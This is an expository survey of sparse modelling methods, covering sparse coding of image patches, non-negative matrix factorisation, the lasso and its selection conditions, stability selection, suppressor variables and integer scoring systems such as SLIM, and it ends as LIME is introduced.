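The L2 norm is the same for both dictionaries, but the L1 norm is lower for the aligned one. A rotation of only 10 degrees raises the L1 norm to 1.16.

Principal component analysis, the standard way to find new variables in data, gets this example wrong. It finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, usually after subtracting the mean. Here all the variation lies along the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the method returns the rotated axes, each of which mixes the two causes.

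The L1 penalty favors the aligned dictionary because the causes occur one at a time. If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the rotated dictionary would have the lower penalty, 1.41 against 2. If the inputs formed a round, bell-shaped cloud, every rotation would have the same average penalty, and the algorithm would return arbitrary entries.

### Edges from photographs

Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary of 192 entries, which they called basis functions, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. Before training, they filtered the images to stop coarse variations in brightness from dominating the error. The algorithm updated the dictionary after every 100 patches, and the dictionary settled after about 400,000 patches.

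Nearly all the entries came to resemble short edges or bars, each at its own position, angle and scale. A few were coarse patterns that spread across the patch. The average entry was 1.3 times as long as it was wide and was sensitive to a range of 1.1 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of the fineness of detail. For simple cells, the ratio is about 2 and the range is about 1.5 octaves. The two researchers called the match reasonable.

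They also compared the learned dictionary with the random one it started from, using the same penalty for both. The entropy of a weight, roughly the number of bits needed to record it, fell from 4.6 with the random dictionary to 4.0 with the learned one, and kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images.

Codes from the random dictionary also had positive kurtosis, which Olshausen and Field attributed to the sparsity penalty. The penalty pushes the weights on any dictionary's entries towards zero, so a sparse code does not by itself show that the entries correspond to anything in the images. The evidence for a correspondence is that the learned dictionary produced much sparser codes than the random control.

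The principal components of natural image patches extended over the whole patch instead of picking out localised edges, and the vast majority did not resemble the receptive field of any known cell in the visual cortex. A few seemed to have an angle, but the angles did not come from edges in the photographs. The researchers got components that looked identical from artificial images with the same amounts of coarse and fine detail, in which they had scrambled the alignment that creates edges.

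*Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) explained why. Principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas a line involves at least three points in a row. Olshausen and Field measured how every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart varied together in a picture of squiggly lines. A new picture built to match those pairwise statistics had no lines, but one built to match the statistics of 3-by-3 blocks of pixels did have them, although each block covered a much smaller area.

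Nobody knows the true components of a photograph, so the researchers also tested the algorithm on artificial images whose components they knew. Each image combined a few active pixels, a few striped patterns called gratings, or a few overlapping edge-like patterns called Gabor functions. Starting from random entries, the algorithm recovered the components in all three cases. This is good evidence that the method finds sparse components where they exist, but it doesn't show what the method would return for data without them.

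The match with simple cells is weaker evidence about the brain, since other goals, such as making the units statistically independent, might well produce similar patterns, as Olshausen and Field acknowledged. Their only evidence of readability was pictures of the dictionary, in which a reader can see the edges. They did not ask anyone to use a code, for example to say what a patch showed from its list of active entries.

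### More entries than dimensions

The 1996 dictionary had 192 entries for 256 pixels, so by a simple count it was not overcomplete. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) explored overcomplete dictionaries, which allow many different codes to rebuild the same image. The sparsity penalty determines which of these codes is used.

In a dictionary with entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the input (1, 1) can be coded as (1, 1, 0), with an L1 size of 2, or as (0, 0, 1.41), with an L1 size of 1.41. Minimizing the L1 penalty gives the second code. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These codes add up to (1, 1, 0), which is not the code chosen for (1, 1), the sum of the two inputs.

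The code is therefore not a linear function of the input, even though the reconstruction is a weighted sum. Olshausen and Field thought this might explain mild departures from linearity in real simple cells. It also makes an entry harder to interpret. The input (1, 1) overlaps with the entry (1, 0), yet that entry stays at zero because another one accounts for the input more sparsely. A weight of zero means that the entry is not needed to reconstruct the input, but its pattern may still be present.

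For the same reason, the pattern that an entry adds to an image can differ from the pattern that activates it. In the 1996 experiment, Olshausen and Field measured how each unit responded to single spots of light at every position. The resulting maps closely resembled the dictionary entries, but the units were more selective than one would expect from the entries alone.

Lewicki and Olshausen later trained one dictionary with as many entries as dimensions and another with twice as many, using image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. Both contained mostly edge-like patterns. The larger dictionary covered positions, angles and scales more densely, so the extra entries were mainly finer variations on the same kind of pattern. The weakest entries looked like checkerboards, which the researchers thought might reflect noise. They measured success by coding efficiency, or how few bits an image needs, and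 the learned dictionaries beat standard ones that mathematicians had designed by hand.

### Parts of faces and topics of articles

Sparse coding allows negative weights, so one entry can cancel part of another. In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung published an algorithm for non-negative matrix factorisation, which forbids this. It approximates a table of data *V* as

*V* ≈ *WH*, with no negative numbers in *W* or *H*

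Each column of *W* is a dictionary entry, and each column of *H* is the code for one image. The method has no sparsity penalty. Zeros arise because a value that would otherwise go negative has to stop at zero, and because a pattern in the wrong place adds error that no other pattern can subtract.

Lee and Seung applied non-negative matrix factorization to 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, to learn a dictionary of 49 entries. Many entries looked like versions of a mouth, a nose or another facial part. Principal components of the same photographs looked like distorted whole faces, and each face was a sum of all 49 components, many of which partly cancelled each other. A clustering method that allowed only one entry per photograph produced 49 typical faces. With the non-negative dictionary, each face used several entries but not all of them.

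The entries that Lee and Seung's method learned were readable because a person can picture adding a nose to a face more easily than subtracting half of one ghostly face from another. The two judged this themselves, by comparing the pictures with their own idea of what the parts of a face are. The photographs also suited the method, because all the faces looked straight ahead and had been aligned by hand, so noses fell on roughly the same pixels. Lee and Seung cautioned that the method might not find parts in pictures taken from very different angles, or of objects with many moving joints.

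They also factorised a table of counts for 15,276 words in 30,991 encyclopedia articles. Each of the 200 entries was now a list of weighted words, which they could interpret from its most frequent words. One list included "president", "congress" and "senate", and another "supreme", "court" and "rights". The code for the article on the US Constitution relied heavily on both. The word "lead" appeared in one list with "copper" and "steel" and in another with "law" and "rules", so the dictionary had separated two of its meanings.

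The word lists were easier to read than the image patterns because the words already had meanings, like the predictors in a lasso formula. Someone still had to look at the top eight words and decide that they formed a topic. Researchers later used similar lists to interpret sparse dictionaries for word vectors.

### Dictionaries as tools for engineers

Engineers wanted learned dictionaries for tasks such as compressing images and removing noise. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) extended *k*-means clustering into K-SVD, one of the best-known algorithms for learning them. *k*-means assigns each data point to its nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. This is an extreme sparse code, with one active entry per input and a weight of exactly 1. K-SVD allows several active entries, with any weights.

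Like the 1996 algorithm, K-SVD alternates between updating the code and updating the dictionary. To compute a code, it typically adds dictionary entries one at a time until it reaches a fixed number of them. At each step, it chooses the entry that best matches the remaining error, then refits the weights by least squares. This limits L0 directly and avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

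The dictionary step updates one entry at a time. The algorithm takes only the inputs that currently use the entry, subtracts the contribution of all the other entries, and uses the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the pattern and weights that best fit what is left. Including the other inputs would give the entry a nonzero weight for almost every input and destroy the sparsity. Aharon and colleagues also found it helpful to replace entries that few inputs used, and to remove one of any pair that had become nearly identical.

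They first tested whether K-SVD could recover a known dictionary. They generated 50 random entries in 20 dimensions, built 1,500 signals, each from three entries, and added varying amounts of noise. They counted how many of the 50 true entries had a near-exact match in the learned dictionary. This test extends the 1996 check on artificial images to an overcomplete dictionary, with a numerical standard for success.

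For real data, they trained a dictionary of 441 entries on 11,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from photographs of faces, with at most ten entries active at a time. They then deleted pixels from a face outside the training set and compared how accurately this dictionary and two hand-designed dictionaries of the same size filled them in. They scored the repairs by reconstruction error, which didn't require anyone to say what any of the 441 entries depicted.

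### Sparse principal components

Statisticians returned to readability by making principal components sparse. A principal component is a weighted sum of all the original variables, and its weights, called loadings, are almost never zero. In *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006) sought components that used only a few variables each. Unlike sparse coding, this approach puts the zeros in the loadings, so every input still has a score on every component.

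Zou and colleagues rewrote principal component analysis as a regression in which a few components predict all the original variables, which let them add a lasso penalty on the loadings. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the loadings and updating the weights that turn the components back into the original variables.

Their main example was a set of 13 measurements on 180 pit props, timbers that hold up the roof of a mine. Statisticians had used these data since 1967 to show how hard principal components are to interpret. Jolliffe, Trendafilov and Uddin (2003), in *Modified Principal Component Technique Based on the LASSO*, had already tried an L1 limit on the same data. The table compares six components from each method, using the variance figures that Zou and colleagues calculated.

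| Method | Nonzero loadings | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary principal components | 78 | 86.9% |
| Jolliffe and colleagues | 47 | 69.3% |
| Zou and colleagues | 18 | 75.8% |
| Keeping only the largest loadings | 18 | 71.9% |

The second sparse component consisted almost entirely of moisture content and specific gravity, whereas the ordinary one used all 13 measurements. Each of the last three was a single measurement, which is easy to read but hardly a new variable. As with the lasso, the claim that the results were easier to interpret came from the method's designers. Zou and colleagues wrote that the important variables in the six components did not overlap, which made interpretation "easier and clearer". The largest loadings do not overlap, but five of the 13 measurements appear in two components.

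They also ran a test with a known answer. They built ten variables from three hidden factors: four from the first, four from the second, and two from the third, which was strongly correlated with the second. Knowing that four variables per component was ideal, they set each method to use four. The sparse method recovered the two groups of four. Keeping only the four largest loadings instead gave a leading component that mixed two variables from the second factor with two from the third. The correct component explained 40.9% of the variance and the mixed one 38.8%. Since both used four variables, a reader who didn't know the true factors would have had little reason to doubt the mixed one.

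In a cancer data set with 16,063 genes, the leading ordinary principal component explained 46% of the variance. A sparse version using 2.5% of the genes explained 40%. A laboratory deciding what to measure would need far fewer genes for the sparse version, but it still includes about 400.

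## When a sparse answer is unique, correct and stable, 2001 to 2017

People who see a formula that predicts exam scores from hours of study and days absent will usually conclude that these variables matter and that height and shoe size do not. That conclusion is safe only if no other short formula fits equally well, if the method would pick the right variables given enough data, and if data from another group of students would produce the same list. In the 2000s, statisticians worked out when a sparse method meets these requirements. Most of their conditions limit how strongly the predictors may correlate with each other.

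### Two copies of one predictor

Suppose the exam data contain two identical columns for hours of study, and each extra hour adds 2 points to the score. A formula can give the whole effect to the first column, with coefficients (2, 0), or to the second, with (0, 2), or split it evenly, with (1, 1). All three make the same predictions and have an L1 size of 2, so the lasso's criterion does not distinguish between them, and the choice depends on the software. A program that adjusts one coefficient at a time, as glmnet does, would give the whole effect to whichever column comes first in the table.

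Ryan Tibshirani's notes on sparse regression explain that, for a given penalty, all lasso solutions make the same predictions for the data, and no two give a predictor opposite signs. The coefficients are unique if the columns are in "general position", a technical condition that excludes exact coincidences such as duplicates. Continuous measurements almost always satisfy it, but a table of yes-or-no answers may not.

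The lasso has one solution for the diary and phone-app records of study time, but because the two columns are nearly the same, chance decides which gets most of the weight. Vidaurre, Bielza and Larrañaga (2013) explain in *A Survey of L1 Regression* that the lasso tends to drop all but one of a set of redundant variables, while ridge regression spreads the effect among them. A reader who sees the app but not the diary in the formula could easily conclude, wrongly, that the diary has nothing to do with the scores.

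Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed the elastic net in 2005 to keep such groups together. It adds ridge's penalty to the lasso's:

minimise Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)² + λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The squares break the tie between the identical columns, because they add up to 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but only 2 for (1, 1). The absolute values still set weak coefficients to zero. Zou and Hastie also limited how far apart the coefficients of two similar predictors can be. If both coefficients are nonzero with the same sign, and each column has length 1,

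|βᵢ − βⱼ| ≤ ‖*y*‖ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the two predictors and ‖*y*‖ is the L2 length of the list of outcomes. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the square root from 1 to 0.14.

The elastic net can also keep more predictors than there are cases, which the lasso cannot. This matters in genetics, where many genes act together and patients are few. Zou and Hastie tried the elastic net on leukaemia data with 7,129 genes and 38 training patients, and it kept 45 genes. The elastic net chooses among near-duplicates less arbitrarily than the lasso, but it gives the reader a longer formula, with two coefficients for study time when one would have predicted about as well.

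### An irrelevant predictor that stands in for two real ones

Correlation can also make the lasso choose a predictor that has no effect, however much data the analyst collects. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, assumed that a linear formula generates the outcome and that only some predictors have nonzero coefficients. They showed that, apart from a technicality, the lasso finds exactly those predictors and the correct signs of their coefficients as the data grow if and only if the data meet what they call the irrepresentable condition.

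To check the condition for one irrelevant predictor, regress it on the true predictors by least squares. Multiply each coefficient from that regression by +1 or −1, according to the sign of the true predictor's effect on the outcome, and add up the results. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant predictor. In symbols,

|*C*₂₁ *C*₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where *C*₁₁ contains the correlations among the true predictors, *C*₂₁ contains those between the irrelevant and the true ones, and β₁ lists the true effects.

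Suppose two true predictors, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are uncorrelated and have effects of 2 and 3, and an irrelevant predictor, *x*₃, has a correlation of 0.6 with each. All three have a variance of 1. Regressing *x*₃ on the other two gives each a coefficient of 0.6. The coefficients sum to 1.2, so the condition fails.

Shrinkage causes the problem. Suppose the lasso kept only the true predictors, with a threshold of 0.5. Their coefficients would be 1.5 and 2.5, leaving 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ unexplained, apart from noise. The lasso can leave out a predictor only if its covariance with the unexplained part is no larger than the threshold. For *x*₃ the covariance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the lasso must include it. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 lowers the covariance to 0.12, which is still too large. No penalty gives a formula that contains *x*₁ and *x*₂ without *x*₃.

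At a threshold of 0.5, the lasso's actual coefficients are about 1.29, 2.29 and 0.36. The lasso includes the irrelevant predictor *x*₃ because one unit of its coefficient replaces 0.6 units of each true coefficient, or 1.2 units in all, which lowers the L1 penalty. If the effects were −2 and 3 instead, the signed sum would be −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, and the lasso could leave *x*₃ out.

Zhao and Yu ran nearly the same experiment on 1,000 simulated cases, with coefficients of ⅔ instead of 0.6. With effects of 2 and 3, the lasso picked the irrelevant predictor first and never dropped it, but with effects of −2 and 3, a suitable penalty removed it.

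The condition holds if every correlation between predictors is smaller than 1/(2*q* − 1), where *q* is the number of true predictors. That limit is 0.33 for two true predictors, 0.11 for five and 0.05 for ten. The condition also holds when correlations shrink steadily with the distance between columns, a common design in simulations. Zhao and Yu tested how often it holds without such a pattern by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of many problem sizes, with all true effects positive. The table gives the percentage that met the condition.

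| Share of predictors with a true effect | 8 predictors | 32 predictors | 256 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in eight | 100% | 83.1% | 19.5% |
| One in four | 72.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| One in two | 33.8% | 1.3% | 0% |

Real data do not come from random matrices, so these percentages do not apply directly to any particular study. But they fall so steeply that an analyst with hundreds of correlated predictors has little reason to assume the condition holds. The condition also matters in samples of ordinary size. In another simulation, with 100 cases and five true predictors out of 32, the lasso's path nearly always included the correct model when the sum was below 0.8, and hardly ever did when it exceeded 1.3.

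An analyst usually cannot check the condition on real data, because that requires knowing which predictors are the true ones. In his notes, Tibshirani also requires that the true predictors not be close to redundant with one another and that the smallest true effect be large enough that the penalty does not shrink it to zero. He calls the full set of assumptions "even stronger (and less believable)" than those needed for accurate estimates of the coefficients. Weaker guarantees about the lasso's predictions need almost no assumptions about the correlations among predictors, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that the lasso has selected the right variables.

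Since shrinkage causes the failure, Zhao and Yu suggested shrinking large coefficients less, though they expected this to make the problem non-convex. The same year, Zou published a convex solution called the adaptive lasso. It first estimates every coefficient, then divides each predictor's penalty by the size of that estimate. In the example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ would hardly shrink, leaving almost nothing for *x*₃ to explain. Zou proved that, for a fixed set of predictors and a growing sample, the adaptive lasso finds the right predictors even where the ordinary lasso cannot.

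### When a sparse code is the only one

Even when the dictionary is known, an input may have more than one short code. In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a condition that guarantees a single shortest code, using a number they called the spark. The spark is the size of the smallest group of dictionary entries in which one entry is a weighted sum of the others. If a code with *k* nonzero weights rebuilds an input exactly, and *k* is less than half the spark, every other exact code has more nonzero weights.

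The proof is by contradiction. If two different codes, each with at most *k* nonzero weights, rebuilt the same input, their difference would have at most 2*k* nonzero weights, and the dictionary entries multiplied by those weights would sum to zero. One of these entries would then be a weighted sum of the others. But the group has fewer entries than the spark, so this contradicts the spark's definition.

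The dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) has a spark of 3, because no two entries are multiples of each other but any one is a weighted sum of the other two. A code with one active entry is therefore unique, but a code with two may not be. For example, the input (2, 1) has three codes with two active entries: (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1.41) and (0, −1, 2.83). Minimising the L1 size selects the second, but any of the three could have produced the input.

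Finding the spark of a large dictionary takes too much computation, so Donoho and Elad also gave a test based on the coherence μ, the largest absolute correlation between any two entries of length 1. If

*k* < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then the code is the unique sparsest one and minimising the L1 size finds it. With a coherence of 0.1, this covers codes of up to five entries. Rearranged, it is the same limit of 1/(2*q* − 1) that Zhao and Yu obtained for correlations between predictors. Noise makes the requirement stricter. Zhao and Yu cite a 2004 result by Donoho and others that bounds the lasso's error only if correlations stay below 1/(4*q* − 1), which at a coherence of 0.1 allows two entries.

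Neuronpedia's million-entry dictionary for Gemma 2 2B is far outside these limits. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a dictionary that large in that space must have a coherence of at least about 0.021. Even at that minimum, the theorem guarantees that a code is the sparsest available only if it has at most 24 active entries, and this dictionary's codes average 107. Because the theorem covers the worst case, many of those codes could still be the sparsest.

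A learned dictionary needs a stronger result, because its entries are unknown too. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer published one in 2015. They assumed that every example is an exact sum of at most *k* entries from a dictionary of *m* entries, and that no two different codes with at most *k* active entries rebuild the same input. They proved that, given enough sufficiently varied examples, any algorithm that finds a dictionary of *m* entries that rebuilds each example with at most *k* active entries has recovered the original dictionary. Only the order and scale of the entries may differ.

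The theorem does not guarantee that an algorithm will achieve the fit, and its conditions are hard to meet. The number of examples required grows with the number of ways to choose *k* entries from *m*, and there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten from the 192 in Olshausen and Field's dictionary. The value of *m* must also be correct. If the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have separate causes that sometimes occur together, a researcher who allows a third entry can shorten the codes by adding (0.71, 0.71), although no third cause exists.

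Hillar and Sommer's most important assumption was that the data really are sums of a few dictionary entries. Donoho and Elad assumed the same for a single input, and Zhao and Yu made a similar assumption, that some true coefficients are zero. Olshausen and Field showed with a random dictionary that short codes alone do not confirm the assumption.

### Ten formulas for the price of a house

The lasso's list of selected variables can be unstable in practice. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted the logarithm of house values in the 2011 American Housing Survey from 150 variables and twelve indicators for missing answers. They randomly divided 51,808 homes into ten parts of about 5,000 and fitted the lasso to each part with the same penalty, so that differences in tuning could not affect the lists.

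Every fit left out more than half the variables, but different fits left out different ones. A grid in the article (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2017) has a row for each variable and a column for each fit, and it shows that few variables were consistently included or left out. Yet the formulas all explained roughly the same share of the variation. The two economists attribute this to variables that can substitute for each other. The number of rooms and the floor area, for example, carry much of the same information, so a formula can use either.

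With about 30 homes for every variable, a small sample does not obviously explain the instability. The grid is limited as evidence because it marks only whether a coefficient is zero. A coefficient that moves between zero and a tiny value therefore looks as unstable as one that moves between zero and a large value.

In another fit to the survey, the lasso left out the number of dining rooms. Mullainathan and Spiess warn against concluding that dining rooms are unimportant to the price, since the lasso might have included them with a different sample. Ordinary least squares would at least give two correlated variables large standard errors, which indicate that the data cannot separate their effects, but the lasso can drop a variable without any such indication. Mullainathan and Spiess also doubt that the housing data satisfy the irrepresentable condition.

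Leo Breiman had described the general problem in a 2001 essay, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. Breiman imagined an analyst looking for the best five predictors out of 30. There are 142,506 sets of five, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest squared error, even though each implies different conclusions about which variables matter.

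Breiman's example uses best subset selection, so the L1 penalty is not the cause. Breiman preferred to combine many models, as in his random forests, which average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Averaging makes the predictions more stable, but the reader no longer has a short formula.

### Keeping only the variables that recur

In 2010, Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed stability selection, a remedy that still gives a short list of predictors. The method runs the lasso on a random half of the cases, records which predictors it selects, and repeats this perhaps 100 times, drawing a new half each time. The analyst then reports only the predictors that the lasso selected in a large share of the runs, with the cutoff typically set between 60% and 90%.

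The method also limits the number of mistakes. If the lasso selects *s* of *p* predictors in an average run, and the analyst requires a share π above one half, then

expected number of false selections ≤ *s*² / ((2π − 1)*p*)

With 1,000 predictors, 20 selections per run and a required share of 90%, the average number of false selections is at most 400/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.5. The proof assumes that the lasso is equally likely to select each irrelevant predictor and that it does no worse than random guessing. Correlated data can easily violate the first assumption, because the lasso selects an irrelevant predictor more often when it resembles a true one.

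Near-duplicates cause a different difficulty. If the diary and the phone app are each selected in about half the runs, neither reaches 60%, and the final list contains no measure of study time. This result is correct in that the data do not favour either record over the other. But a reader who assumes that anything missing from the list is irrelevant will make a worse mistake than with the ordinary lasso, which would have kept one of them.

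A predictor that is selected repeatedly can still be irrelevant. In the example with correlations of 0.6, the ordinary lasso would select the irrelevant *x*₃ in nearly every half-sample, given enough data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore proposed a version that also varies each predictor's penalty at random between runs. Doubling the threshold for *x*₃ from 0.5 to 1 while the others stay at 0.5 keeps it out, because its covariance with the unexplained part is only 0.6. The true predictors are still selected after such changes, so *x*₃ appears less often than they do. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this version can find the right predictors under weaker conditions than the ordinary lasso needs.

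### Weights that cancel noise

A formula can be unique, correct and stable and still mislead someone who takes a nonzero weight as a sign that a variable is related to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the problem with recordings of brain activity. Suppose one channel records a brain signal *s* plus interference *d* from the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat:

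*x*₁ = *s* + *d* and *x*₂ = *d*, so *s* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

The best formula gives the channels weights of 1 and −1, even though the second channel contains none of the signal. If the heartbeat varies independently of the signal and has four times its variance, the first channel alone explains 20% of the variation in *s*, and both together explain all of it. Cross-validation would therefore favour keeping the second channel, and a new recording would lead to the same choice. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

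A suppressor's weight can be the largest in the formula. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second had 0.04, close to its designed value of zero. The best classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output had a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

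The same thing can happen with a short medical formula. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may use age to correct for the baseline. An invented version might be

risk score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age

A doctor could take the minus sign to mean that growing older protects against the disease. Removing age from the formula would make its predictions worse, so an experiment that measures importance by deleting variables would seem to confirm that age matters to the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept that a sparse model leaves fewer variables to investigate, but point out that a remaining variable can still be a suppressor.

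Researchers often misread weights in the way these examples show. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, a study of children's brain scans and behaviour, reports that most earlier studies of this kind had interpreted either the regression weights or the selected features. In its own example, a variable that measures only head motion gets the same weight as the variable that carries the information.

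The 2013 paper attributes the problem to the direction of the model. A backward model, such as a lasso formula, computes the quantity of interest from the measurements, so its weights also serve to remove noise. A forward model describes how the quantity of interest produces the measurements. Sparse coding's dictionary is a forward model, because each entry shows what one component adds to the input. If the dictionary is correct, its entries do not have the suppressor problem, but the weights that compute a code from an input can still have it.

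For linear models, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into a forward model by calculating the covariance between each measurement and the formula's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is *s*, which has zero covariance with the second channel. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same zero covariance for a classifier with two correlated inputs.

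These covariances also resolve the tie between identical columns, because they depend only on the formula's output, which is the same for coefficients of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). But they do not separate direct effects from indirect ones. For the true formula 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ in the earlier example, the covariance of the irrelevant *x*₃ with the output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3, the same as that of *x*₂. Any measurement that correlates with the output gets a nonzero value, so the list is usually no longer short.

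## Short models proposed in place of black boxes, 2013 to 2022

Doctors and criminologists used very short formulas long before the lasso. Their scoring systems are sparse linear models with small whole numbers as coefficients, so a person can add up the points without a computer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces them to a 1928 score for parole violation, which gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Physicians have since developed hundreds. The designers of CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk, simply gave two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. Other designers fitted a logistic regression, multiplied the coefficients by ten and rounded them.

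In *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013) wanted to learn scoring systems from data. They argued that the lasso was not designed for this, because its penalty serves mainly to improve predictions and its coefficients are not whole numbers. They made short formulas a requirement, whereas Tibshirani had presented them as a benefit of a method that predicts well.

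### Whole-number points

Their method, the Supersparse Linear Integer Model or SLIM, counts mistakes and nonzero coefficients directly. In the fuller version that Ustun and Rudin (2015) published in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, it chooses the points to

minimise (share of cases misclassified) + C₀ × (number of nonzero coefficients)

where every coefficient must be a whole number, usually between −10 and 10. With C₀ = 0.01, a predictor gets points only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The lasso's λ has no such simple meaning. A tiny L1 penalty is also there to make the method prefer points of 1 and 1 to points of 2 and 2, which would give the same predictions.

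Both counts change in jumps, so an algorithm can't find the minimum by following a slope downhill. With 33 predictors, there are more than 10⁴³ ways to assign the points. Ustun and Rudin expressed the task as an integer program, a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each patient records whether the score misclassifies that patient, and another for each predictor records whether it has any points. A commercial solver divides the possible scores into groups and calculates a limit on how well any score in a group could do. It discards a group if it has already found a score better than that limit. Once no groups remain, the solver has proved that no better score exists. With ten minutes for each fit, it completed this proof for every model on four of eight public data sets. On the other four, it sometimes returned the best score it had found without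 completing the proof.

### A score sheet for sleep apnoea

Ustun and Rudin built one score with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, using 33 yes-or-no facts about each of 1,922 patients. About 77% of the patients had obstructive sleep apnoea, in which a blocked airway interrupts breathing during sleep. The doctors required that the score wrongly flag at most 20% of patients without apnoea, use at most five predictors, and never contradict medical knowledge about whether a factor raises or lowers the risk.

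| Patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

The score predicts apnoea if the total is above 1. A 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 33 gets 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so the score predicts that she has apnoea.

The doctors also put the score into words, and Ustun and Rudin printed the result. Both groups knew the model well, and it has only five whole numbers, but the description is wrong for women. In this version, a man has apnoea if he is 60 or over, has high blood pressure, or has a body mass index of at least 30, which matches the score. A woman must have a body mass index of at least 40 and also be 60 or over or have high blood pressure. This wrongly excludes women who are 60 or over and have high blood pressure but a body mass index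 below 40, such as the woman above, who scores 4. A correct rule for women would require any two of age 60 or over, high blood pressure and a body mass index of at least 40, and would be just as short.

The table below compares the score with some competing models, using tenfold cross-validation. Sensitivity is the share of apnoea cases that a model detects.

| Method | Predictors | Sensitivity | Wrongly flagged |
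|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Elastic net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Ridge | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |

The lasso's formula gives positive weights to snoring and high blood pressure and a negative one to being female. With these weights, it flags only men who both snore and have high blood pressure. The lasso also raised fewer false alarms, which accounts for part of the difference in sensitivity. But SLIM still did better at equal false-alarm rates, and the lasso needed at least eight coefficients to match SLIM's sensitivity. The comparison did not include the relaxed lasso, which might have narrowed the gap by removing the shrinkage. Ridge regression's sensitivity was only about five percentage points higher than SLIM's, and it needed 30 predictors.

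SLIM gives only a yes or a no. A successor, RiskSLIM, attaches a probability to each point total. Rudin reproduces a five-line RiskSLIM score for the risk of arrest within three years of release, in which a total of 1 means a 50% risk, 2 means 73% and 3 means 88%.

### Exact subset selection

The same kind of solver revived best subset selection, which statisticians had considered impractical beyond about 30 predictors. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) calculated that better software and hardware had made integer programming about 200 billion times faster in some twenty years. With hundreds of predictors and thousands of cases, they found provably best subsets in minutes. With thousands of predictors and 50 or 100 cases, they found good subsets in minutes but needed hours to prove that a subset was the best. In their simulations,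 the exact method gave sparser formulas and better predictions than the lasso.

Hastie and colleagues replied with a large set of simulations in which the lasso won when the data were noisy. They objected to the signal-to-noise ratios that Bertsimas and colleagues had used, which ranged from about 2 to 10. At a ratio of 6, a perfect formula would explain 86% of the variation, which they called "unheard of". In their experience, 20% may be more typical of noisy observational data.

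They also rejected the idea that the exact answer is the ideal and the lasso a rough approximation to it. That idea holds when the data have no noise. With noise, a search through every subset has many chances to fit accidents in the data, so a five-term formula found this way can be more flexible than one whose five terms the analyst fixed in advance. A reader can't see this difference from the formula's length alone. The lasso's shrinkage offsets the added flexibility.

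### Short explanations of long models

Other researchers kept the black box, a model whose workings are too complicated or secret for people to follow, and made only the explanation short. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain why a classifier assigned a message to a newsgroup on atheism, LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then follows the lasso path until it has selected *K* words and refits their weights by least squares, like a relaxed lasso with all the shrinkage removed. For a photograph, it greys out patches instead of deleting words.

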